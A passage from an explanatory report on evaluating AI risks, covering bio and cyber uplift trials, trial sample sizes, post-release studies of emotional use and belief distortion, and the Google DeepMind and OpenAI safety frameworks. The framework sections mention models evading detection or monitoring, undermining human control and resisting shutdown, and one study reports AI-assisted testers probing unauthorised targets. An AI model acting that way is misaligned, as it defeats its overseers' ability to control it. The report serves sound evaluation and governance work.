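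The laboratory trial did find signs of a benefit. Among participants with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059). The group with models also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). These results are weak evidence that models modestly increased success, though they are good evidence against a dramatic increase.

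The fourfold gain on computer tasks also calls for caution, because only ten people did all the multiple-choice and written tasks. They had no science background and alternated between working with and without models. Ten people are a small sample for generalizing about novices, however many questions they answered.

Amazon's trial tested whether a model helps people write a new plan and whether it helps them improve one they have already written. One group wrote a plan with the model from the start, a second wrote one without it, and a third wrote one without it and revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which involved AI. Amazon counted uplift as material only if the gain was at least 10% of the grading scale, was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and appeared both in plans written with the model from the start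 and in revised plans.

Under this rule, a model that helped only with revision would not count, although it could be useful to an attacker who already had a plan. In the chemical domain, the model improved the operational side of revised plans almost enough to reach the threshold, but not their science. The MIT framework recommends a more lenient approach, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, and advises researchers to publish results both with and without the correction. Amazon acted on results close to its thresholds as well as those above them, changing the model's training and content filters before release. A retest found no result above the thresholds.

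The same trial shows that expert-level answers are not enough to establish uplift. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert level or better in 69% of the chemical cases they assessed, yet the model did not meet the test for material uplift in the chemical domain.

Anthropic's graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. Mythos Preview users wrote significantly better protocols than the control group, but none was complete. Their protocols averaged 4.3 errors, and Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. Five runs by the model alone averaged 4.0 errors, so the biologists added no measurable benefit.

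Opus 4.6 users made more critical errors (6.6) than Opus 4.5 users did in an earlier trial (5.6). The newer model may have been less helpful, but with ten people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. The earlier participants also had four days to use their 16 hours, rather than three.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 10% of people can complete a task without a model and 20% can with one. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

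(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 − 0.10)² ≈ 196

So the trial needs about 200 people per group, or 400 in total. The MIT framework recommends 95% power for safety trials. Using 95% power replaces 0.84 with 1.645 and raises the number to about 325 per group.

With only 75 people per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 11 percentage points either side of the observed difference:

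1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 75 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 75) ≈ 0.113

If the researchers observed success rates of 10% and 20%, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 21 percentage points. Because that interval includes zero, they would have to report no significant difference, even though the success rate had doubled in their data. A trial of this size would miss a true doubling from 10% to 20% about 60% of the time.

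Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per group because they expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. But only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. The researchers calculate that, at the control group's actual success rate, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Their interval for the ratio of success rates, 0.24 to 2.62, is compatible with a doubling or a fall of three quarters. But it excludes a fivefold increase, which the MIT framework gives as an example of the smallest effect that might cause concern. Whether the trial is reassuring therefore depends on how large an increase would be dangerous. Researchers should decide this in advance and then use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out an increase that large, because a non-significant result doesn't rule it out by itself.

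Many earlier trials were even smaller. Among the public studies the framework lists, RAND's had 15 teams and OpenAI's had 25 people in each condition, and neither found a significant effect. Measuring partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did, can provide more information about each participant, but a model may help with the early steps and not with the one that stops most people.

### Results in cybersecurity and how quickly they date

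The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) commissioned RAND's cybersecurity trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The researchers split 157 participants evenly between a group with AI access and a control group, and gave them three simulated attacks to carry out from start to finish. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most estimates of how much AI helped were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. AI helped novices most with the first questions, and Aguirre and colleagues interpret this to mean that it helped them get started more than it helped them carry out the attack.

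RAND published these results in May 2026. A month later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from simple prompts that contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge.

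Newer models are only part of the explanation. The people in the trial used chatbots and had to carry out the advice themselves, whereas Claude Code runs commands directly. Once an agent can finish the task alone, an attacker needs little more than the ability to install it. The trial may therefore have measured 2025 chatbots correctly but still been a poor guide to what a novice could do a few months later.

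On a less structured task, people can still make a large difference. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which testers look for weaknesses in a network by trying to break into it with the owner's permission. They matched 40 participants in 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair access to Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. After eight hours, the group with AI had more valid findings and had reached more of the network, although someone without AI had the highest individual score. The same AI working alone failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine, so testing it alone would have underestimated what people could do with it. RAND's trial, which tested people using chatbots, did not indicate what an agent would soon do alone.

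Yu and colleagues also found that participants with AI tested far more targets that they did not have permission to attack. An uplift trial that scores only success would miss this kind of harm, which can happen even when the user means well.

Results from biology trials also go out of date quickly. Two new models came out during Hong's eight-week trial, and the results appeared about six months after it ended. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that performance in some areas doubles every eight months. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* had reported that the company's own assessments showed its model Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift.

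### Whether a safe task predicts a dangerous one

Researchers can't ethically ask people to build a weapon, so they test substitute tasks, each of which leaves out part of the real one. Hong's participants had a fully equipped laboratory and worked on separate tasks, so they never had to obtain materials or combine the steps. In Amazon's trial, nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only estimate whether they would work. RAND's simulated networks had no defenders to notice an attack and respond.

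Leaving out obstacles probably makes the success rates too high in both groups. The effect on uplift is harder to predict, because a model might help either more or less with the missing steps than with the tested ones.

Under the MIT framework, researchers would describe tasks by features such as the expertise, time and materials they require, and calculate how similar the tasks are. They would then check whether uplift on one safe task predicts uplift on similar ones. The main text suggests that a good stand-in should explain more than 25% of the variation in results on those tasks. The appendix sets a much weaker standard, a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation. Either standard would allow most of the variation to go unexplained, and researchers would still not have tested whether uplift on a safe task predicts uplift on a dangerous one.

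The method may be more useful for rejecting bad stand-ins. If uplift on written questions doesn't predict uplift in a harmless laboratory procedure, there is little reason to trust it to predict uplift in a dangerous one. The contrast between the trials by Zhang and Hong suggests that written questions may not predict laboratory uplift, although a proper test would give the same participants both kinds of task.

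### When a trial is too slow for a release

According to the Los Alamos study, getting ethical approval, running the experiment and interpreting the results could take weeks to months. A lab may therefore have to start a trial before the model is finished. Anthropic ran its Mythos Preview trials on an earlier version of the model, then compared the two versions' scores on automated tests to check that they were similar enough. This approach is reasonable unless later training adds a useful ability that the automated tests don't measure.

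A lab can also skip the trial and assume the model is dangerous. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026), Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. It treated Mythos 5.1 as already able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, and applied the corresponding safeguards. A trial could hardly have led to a more cautious assumption, but it could have shown whether the safeguards were stricter than necessary, which matters to the legitimate researchers they obstruct.

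To assess whether Mythos 5.1 could replace rare experts in developing new weapons, Anthropic used expert red teaming, automated tests and a small exercise on a defensive problem. Five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of other biologists.

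This exercise could not measure uplift because every team used the model. Seven of nine participants believed the task would have been impossible without the model, but such beliefs are a poor substitute for a control group. In Hong's trial, people without a model became more convinced over the eight weeks that one would have helped them, while people with a model became less convinced that it was helping them.

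The MIT framework suggests forecasting uplift from benchmark scores, using data from earlier trials, and running a new trial when the forecast crosses a set threshold. There is little data for such a forecast. The framework lists only nine uplift ratios, seven of them from Anthropic, and they come from several different tasks. A forecast for a new frontier model would also have to extrapolate beyond the models in the earlier trials.

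If a past trial's tasks can be done on a computer, rerunning them with the AI alone is a simpler warning system. RAND's retest was cheap and took less than an hour per challenge. A lab could run a similar retest before every release and start a new trial with people when the results change sharply.

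## Measuring effects on users and society after release

Tests before release can't establish how often harmful conversations will happen, who will have them, or how those people will be doing a year later. Researchers have to study real use to find out. In the eight-week persuasion experiment, for example, the chatbot rarely had a chance to raise its subject, which researchers couldn't have learned from a single staged conversation.

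Evaluators have five main ways to study a model after release:

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy-preserving analysis of conversations | How common a topic or behaviour is in real use | No information about what users do after closing the chat |
| User surveys | Feelings and habits that users don't mention to a chatbot | People misjudge themselves, and some groups reply more than others |
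| Trials lasting weeks | Whether one way of using a chatbot causes a change | They usually end before slow effects appear |
| Incident records | That a kind of harm can happen, and how | No count of the times when nothing went wrong |
| Field tests | How people use a system in a realistic setting, and what they do next | Slow, expensive and tied to particular settings |

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

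The first large example was OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), published jointly with the MIT Media Lab. It combines an analysis of real use with a randomised trial.

OpenAI used automated classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to detect emotional cues, such as affection towards the chatbot, in nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions without anyone having to read them. It also surveyed more than 4,000 users. Emotional engagement was rare, and a small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of it. These users were more likely to say they considered ChatGPT a friend.

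In the trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

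The chatbot's voice versions initially seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones, but less dependence. In every group, people who spent longer with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less.

Random assignment doesn't help explain that last result, because participants decided how far to exceed the five-minute minimum. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are lonely before they start, and 30% of the lonely users become heavy users, compared with 10% of the rest. Then 60 of the 140 heavy users (43%) would have been lonely from the start, compared with 140 of the 860 light users (16%). Heavy users would be more than twice as likely to be lonely even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone's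 loneliness.

Researchers can adjust for how lonely people were at the start, but something that happens during the month, such as a breakup, could increase both loneliness and chatbot use. A trial that randomly limited some participants' daily minutes would deal with this better. The MIT trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so researchers could compare different ways of using ChatGPT but could not compare people who used it with people who didn't.

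### How Anthropic studies the use of Claude

Anthropic uses a tool called Clio to analyse conversations. A language model summarises each conversation without identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries and discards groups that are too small to be anonymous. Analysts see the remaining groups instead of the conversations themselves.

In June 2025 Anthropic used Clio to analyze about 4.5 million conversations and found that 2.9% involved emotional support, advice or companionship. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. Users' language tended to become slightly more positive by the end of these conversations. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because someone can sound happier at the end of a conversation even if relying on such conversations leaves them worse off in the long run.

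In January 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of about 1.5 million conversations. It searched for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, rather than for emotional topics. For example, the AI might confirm a conspiracy theory or write a message to a partner that the user sends unchanged. Severe distortion of a user's beliefs appeared possible in roughly one conversation in 1,300. Users tended to rate the potentially distorting conversations more favourably than others, so a company that relied on ratings to find this problem could make it worse.

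Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in February 2025, uses the same approach to study work. It matches conversations to a US government list of the tasks that make up each occupation. In the first report, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations. They worked with the model in 57% of cases and handed the task to it in 43%. These figures describe what people ask Claude to do. To find out whether those people earn more, lose their jobs or do worse work, researchers would have to link usage to records from employers or governments.

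### How a small percentage becomes millions of people

OpenAI built on its work with MIT to define emotional reliance for its October 2025 estimates of how many users show signs of crisis or unhealthy attachment. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that the number had passed 900 million by February 2026, and in September OpenAI put it at more than one billion. The last column of the table applies the 2025 rates to one billion users.

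| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) used the same calculation for its headline. If the rates had stayed the same, user growth alone would have raised the number of people who talk to ChatGPT about suicide each week by 300,000 within a year. The number of people a model harms can therefore rise even if the company makes it somewhat safer.

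The rows can't be added together, because some users show more than one sign. With a billion users, the weekly total could be anywhere from 1.5 million, if the groups overlap completely, to 3.7 million, if they don't overlap at all. Yearly totals are far less certain. For suicidal planning alone, the total could be anywhere from 1.5 million, if the same people show signs every week, to 78 million, if different people do each week. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing how many of the users it counts in one week are counted again in the next.

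These figures show how many users were in trouble, not how many ChatGPT harmed, and a good reply could save a life. To estimate harm, an evaluator also needs to know how often the model responds badly and what happens afterwards.

OpenAI estimated that its updates had cut the rate of responses that didn't fully comply with its policy on suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it didn't publish the rate itself. If 10% of the 1.5 million people had previously received such a response in a given week, about 52,000 would still receive one after the updates. If the earlier figure was 1%, about 5,000 would. Some of these responses might have only minor faults, so even the absolute rate would need a breakdown by severity.

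### Police referrals and the promised safety report

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would publish a Community Safety Report every six months, covering violence prevention, other community safety issues and how well its safeguards work. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The main figure OpenAI has released so far is the number of referrals it made to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, which was more than 200. It believes these referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots.

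Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no number of arrests. If the next figure is 300, the increase could reflect more violence, more users, better detection or a greater willingness to call the police. Staffing could also affect the number of referrals. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review.

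OpenAI's evidence that the referrals work includes a news report about a Brazilian farmer. Investigators accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. He spent 54 days in custody and then had to wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son. His lawyer denies he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

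The referral may have saved a child's life, although nobody can know what the man would have done otherwise. The missing replies matter to evaluators as well as to a court because they would show whether ChatGPT discouraged him, encouraged him or went along with the conversation. A count of referrals includes none of this. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* says the company made 126,597 reports about child safety between January and June 2026. That count is useful as a measure of the company's reporting, but it doesn't show how much abuse its products caused or prevented.

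Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user keeps fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. OpenAI planned to introduce these new safeguards gradually, so it could measure their effects by starting with randomly chosen accounts and comparing them with the rest. The comparison would need to include more than later chats on ChatGPT, because a user whose conversations keep ending may move to another company's chatbot. OpenAI's data would then show a fall in violent conversations even if the user were still having them elsewhere.

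### Whether usage data can show that a safeguard works

OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, from October 2026, shows how easy it is to read too much into usage data. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that average and adds that less than 2% of teenagers use the chatbot for more than three hours without a break, which could be nearly 20,000 of every million teenage users. The average is reassuring about typical teenagers but is little help in assessing those at greatest risk.

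The report also covers ChatGPT's occasional reminders to take a break. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder paused or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures were working, but many of these teenagers might have stopped within five minutes anyway. If 48% stopped after a reminder and 45% would have stopped without one, the reminder would have affected only 3% of them.

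OpenAI could find out by withholding the reminder from a random tenth of teenagers when it would normally appear. This would cost little and, because the reminder only suggests taking a break, would raise few ethical concerns. The experiment wouldn't show whether the teenagers slept better or saw more of their friends, so OpenAI would also need to survey some of them and perhaps their parents.

An outside test of the same product led to a dispute that only OpenAI's data can fully settle. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched its teen mode in August 2026. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that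 linked accounts can take hours to activate and that most of the tests had probably finished before that happened. Common Sense Media countered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

Both sides could be right about some of the accounts, but a parent who links an account during a crisis would want to know about a delay of several hours. OpenAI could resolve most of the disagreement by publishing how long activation takes, what share of real conversations that met its alert criteria led to an alert, and how quickly those alerts were sent.

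Most of the evidence discussed so far is hard for outsiders to check, because only the lab can run a classifier over its users' conversations. Transluce used anonymised patterns shared by OpenAI and Anthropic to make its simulated users more realistic, but it couldn't use them to recalculate the labs' own figures. The lab also doesn't know which users lost a job, left a partner or went to hospital, and the organisations that do know generally don't have the chats.

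### Field tests

Field testers observe people using a system in something like its normal setting. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made field testing one of three levels of testing in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. The other two are model testing, which checks whether an application can do what its developer claims, and red teaming.

Testing the same application at all three levels helps distinguish possible failures from common ones. One task in ARIA's pilot was to discuss television series without giving away the plot, a harmless stand-in for protecting sensitive information. If red teamers extracted spoilers in 40% of their conversations and ordinary users came across them in 1%, the developer would know that the safeguard was weak against deliberate attack but mostly adequate for normal use. However, tests in which volunteers work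 through a set scenario won't show how a product changes a workplace over a year.

Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, set out a longer process. Reva Schwartz previously led ARIA at NIST. The framework has six stages, which the paper illustrates with a school that is worried about teachers and students relying too much on a chatbot:

1. Contextualize: school leaders, teachers and the community explain what worries them, and evaluators turn this into a specific concern, such as teachers deferring to the chatbot instead of using their own judgment.
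2. Identify: evaluators decide what behaviour would count as evidence and how to record it.
3. Represent: teachers with different experience, from different schools, try the system in realistic conditions. The evaluators also recruit people who don't use AI, since it can affect them too.
4. Compare: evaluators analyse how often teachers check AI-generated quizzes against what students are supposed to learn, along with chat transcripts and students' results.
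5. Learn: participants and school leaders discuss the findings and decide what to change.
6. Extend: the district, schools and teachers keep monitoring use, and start again if conditions change.

This approach is useful because it starts with what the school needs to know. A lab might measure whether the chatbot's quizzes are accurate and never notice that teachers have stopped reading them. But evaluators still have to interpret the results. A teacher who checks fewer quizzes may have become careless or may have correctly learned that the quizzes are good. Evaluators could tell the difference by adding a few deliberate mistakes to quizzes that students will never see and recording how many the teacher catches.

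Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of evaluation is slower and more expensive than automated testing, and that many teams couldn't sustain it alone. The school is an illustration, so the paper doesn't yet provide evidence that the process finds problems that cheaper methods miss. The framework allows for comparison groups but doesn't require them, so a school could complete all six stages without one and still not know whether the chatbot had changed students' results.

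### Evaluating for users of different ages

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that evaluators implicitly test AI systems for a typical, healthy adult. They propose matching evaluation to the user's stage of life, using five factors that affect how easily a system's behaviour turns into harm:

- how well the user understands what the system is and where it fails
- how easily the user can stop using it
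- whether the user is still learning, or trying to maintain, a skill that the system takes over
- how much money, authority or medical risk depends on the user's decisions
- how likely the system is to replace human company

A made-up drug interaction may do little harm if a child reads it in a homework answer, but it could kill a retired person who manages his own medication. Williams and Scurrell judge that four of the five factors are elevated after age 65, more than at any other stage of life, although nearly all existing protections are for children.

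Testing for each age group would start with simulated users, then involve experts such as child psychologists or specialists in ageing, and finish with monitoring after release. Monitoring each group separately matters because an average can hide a problem in a small group. If 5% of users are over 65 and their rate of harm doubles from 1% to 2% while everyone else's stays at 1%, the overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.05%.

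The proposal needs testing before anyone uses it to score companies. Williams and Scurrell describe the five factors as hypotheses, and counting them assumes that each matters equally. Their claim that vulnerability peaks at both ends of life doesn't quite match their table, where children under eight have two elevated factors and teenagers have three. Monitoring by age also requires the company to know or guess its users' ages. OpenAI already estimates whether a user is under 18, but Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to publishing how often those estimates are wrong. Guessing which older users are in cognitive decline would be much more intrusive.

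Williams and Scurrell support their case with incident records from the Stanford AI Index, which counted 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They consider these counts severe underestimates and take the increase as a sign that companies are releasing AI faster than anyone can check its safety. The counts alone can't establish this, though it may be true. If people used AI three times as much in 2025 as in 2023, the number of recorded incidents per use fell. Journalists may also have become more interested in reporting incidents. The records are more useful for finding kinds of harm that nobody had thought to test for, such as a voice assistant telling a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug.

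### Societal effects without an accepted measure

Researchers have no agreed measure for some of the most important effects, such as the loss of skills. Williams and Scurrell suspect that people who rely on AI early in their careers may never develop professional judgment, but nobody has systematically documented this. Research on handing mental work to machines mostly concerns adults who already had the skill.

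It is also unclear how to measure whether AI replaces human company. Hours spent with a chatbot are a poor measure, because an isolated widower might otherwise have spent them watching television. New York State has given older people companion robots to reduce isolation, but Williams and Scurrell consider it an open question whether such robots add to human contact or replace it.

Effects on organisations are also hard to measure. According to Schwartz and colleagues, estimates of the return on AI investment rely on surveys of executives, whose answers may reflect their hopes more than what has changed. There is no standard way to measure the risk that many institutions make the same mistake at once because they use the same model. Errors at a hundred hospitals are easier to cope with if they occur at one hospital a month than if they all occur in the same week, even if the average rate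 is the same.

Several of these effects are hard to measure mainly because there is no baseline from before people started using AI. A law firm could test its junior lawyers without AI every year to see whether they are losing the ability to research a case. But the first test has to take place before the firm introduces AI, or at least while some of its lawyers still work without it. Such comparison groups will become harder to find as AI use spreads.

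## Turning test results into a release decision

A lab has to decide whether to release a model long before anyone can measure its effect on loneliness or professional skills. For severe risks, the largest developers have written down how they get from test results to a decision. The details differ, but there are six main steps:

1. Threshold: before testing, the lab describes a level of ability that would be dangerous without safeguards.
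2. Early warning: it regularly runs quick tests, with an alarm set somewhat below the threshold.
3. Fuller assessment: if the alarm goes off, experts examine whether the model has reached the threshold.
4. Safeguards: if it has, or if nobody can rule it out, the lab adds protection against misuse and against theft of the model.
5. Residual risk: staff judge how much risk remains with the safeguards in place.
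6. Approval: senior people accept that risk or hold the model back.

A lab can still release a model that reaches a capability threshold if it shows that its safeguards are good enough. This is usually harder to test than whether the model has a given ability.

### From a written threshold to a score

OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026, show how a lab turns a description of a risk into numerical thresholds. The risk is that the model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. No quick test measures this directly, so OpenAI uses four written tests of laboratory troubleshooting and gives each an "indicative threshold" based on how well experts did.

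| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column counts refusals as correct because a model that refuses a dangerous question may know the answer. On the 60-question tacit knowledge test, Astra answered 38 questions correctly and refused 16. Counting those refusals as correct raises its score to 54, which puts it over the threshold.

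Astra passed three of the four thresholds, but OpenAI thinks the tests for two of those three may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI treated the model as dangerous as a precaution and noted that laboratory trials might change this conclusion. That seems right, given how little AI models helped novices in the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

For more advanced abilities, such as designing new pathogens, there is often no expert score to use as a threshold. OpenAI set three of its four thresholds for these abilities partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that choosing a number was difficult. Astra did not reach any of the four thresholds.

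### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. It was still the latest version listed on the company's *Frontier safety* page in July, and no later one seems to have appeared since.

The main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower and concern significant but not severe harm. RAND developed the scale for the security levels in the table. Google DeepMind's level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups.

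| Domain | Tracked level | Critical level | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber | None | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
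| Machine learning research and misalignment | Has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google DeepMind can't rule out its undermining human control | Has substantially accelerated AI progress | 3 |
| | | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | 4 |

Google DeepMind assesses every new frontier model against these levels before its first external release, though it may skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It assesses a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine the case for accepting the risk.

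Each critical level has an alert threshold slightly below it, to allow for progress between assessments. Suppose a critical level corresponds to a score of 80 on some test, models gain 5 points a month, and the lab runs a full assessment every three months. The alert threshold should then be 65 or lower. If progress speeds up to 8 points a month, the threshold should drop to 56 or lower.

Google DeepMind can adjust an alert threshold when progress speeds up. It can also update a threshold that a model has just crossed, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable. Updating a crossed threshold is sensible if the test was too easy, but it would also be a convenient way to dismiss a valid warning. If Google DeepMind published the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change, outsiders could better judge whether the change was justified.

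A model that reaches either level needs a residual risk assessment. At a critical level, Google DeepMind also writes a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. For biological weapons, the argument might be that an attacker would need help with dozens of steps, that filters block most requests for that help, and that skilled testers failed to get past the filters. A reviewer can challenge each claim separately. For example, if the testers had only two days, their failure is weak evidence that an attacker with six months would also fail.

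The "appropriate governance function" then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind doesn't name this body and acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the tracked levels but finds the governance section thin.

Manipulation has no tracked level, and Google DeepMind automatically considers the risk acceptable if a model reaches no level at all. If a model helped with chemical weapons enough to threaten significant but not severe harm, the framework would require safeguards and a review. It would require neither if the model threatened harm on the same scale through manipulation, although Google's other policies would still apply.

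It is also unclear what result would put a model at the critical level for manipulation. A company representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that the company's tests for this ability included studies with human participants. Even a large effect in such a study, like the one Akbulut and colleagues found in finance, would not be enough by itself to show "expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind would also have to estimate how many people the model could reach, how long the effect would last and how much money they would lose. The company calls this threshold exploratory. A tracked level could require less, such as a measurable effect on real spending a month after the conversation.

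### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. Before release, a model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends whether the safeguards are sufficient, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework is a weak commitment because it doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that safeguards work. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" could mean that one attacker in ten gets past the safeguards or one in a million.

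OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets legal requirements. The Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document sorts abilities into three tiers, and the top two are close to High and Critical:

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Gives help similar to public sources, or technical help with known methods | Lets small groups scale up attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack |
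| CBRN | Adds little to a search engine, or gives experts minor help | Gives people with basic training meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats | Helps an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help |
| Loss of control | Does complex tasks less well than experts; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations | Matches experts on long tasks and can reliably evade detection | Outperforms the best experts; monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control |
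| Harmful manipulation | None | None | None |

The tiers for loss of control are also exploratory, except those for the risks of AI self-improvement. Manipulation has no tiers, so no test result can move a model to a higher one.

OpenAI treats any foreseeable and material risk of severe harm as systemic, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. This is much lower than the threshold in its Preparedness Framework, which is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The lower threshold only helps define which risks OpenAI must manage. OpenAI weighs the probability of harm as well as its scale, but it has published no maximum probability above which it must hold back a release.

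If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. If it accepts the risk, it records its justification and the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it. For example, a justification that depends on attackers being unable to copy the model would no longer hold if the model were stolen.

In August 2026, OpenAI promised a new version of its Preparedness Framework. It doesn't seem to have published one by early December, so the April 2025 version, with its High and Critical levels, appears to remain in force. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues (reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results). The company was still working on a framework to codify the practice. On 18 November, it published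 *Managing frontier AI risk*, about safeguards during research, internal use and public release.

### Legal duties and Anthropic's policies

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also known as SB 53, and the EU Code of Practice both require companies to explain how they manage these risks. As OpenAI describes its own duties, the two overlap considerably:

- In California, it must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, produce a transparency report for each covered model, and report critical safety incidents to the authorities.
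- Under the EU Code, it must have a safety and security framework (of which it publishes a summary), assess and reduce systemic risks, protect its models against cyberattack, and write a report on each covered model. It must update that report if its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold.

OpenAI reviews its framework at least once a year and publishes any material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. Every six months it considers whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. If it finds that it has not followed its framework under the EU Code, it will write a plan to correct this.

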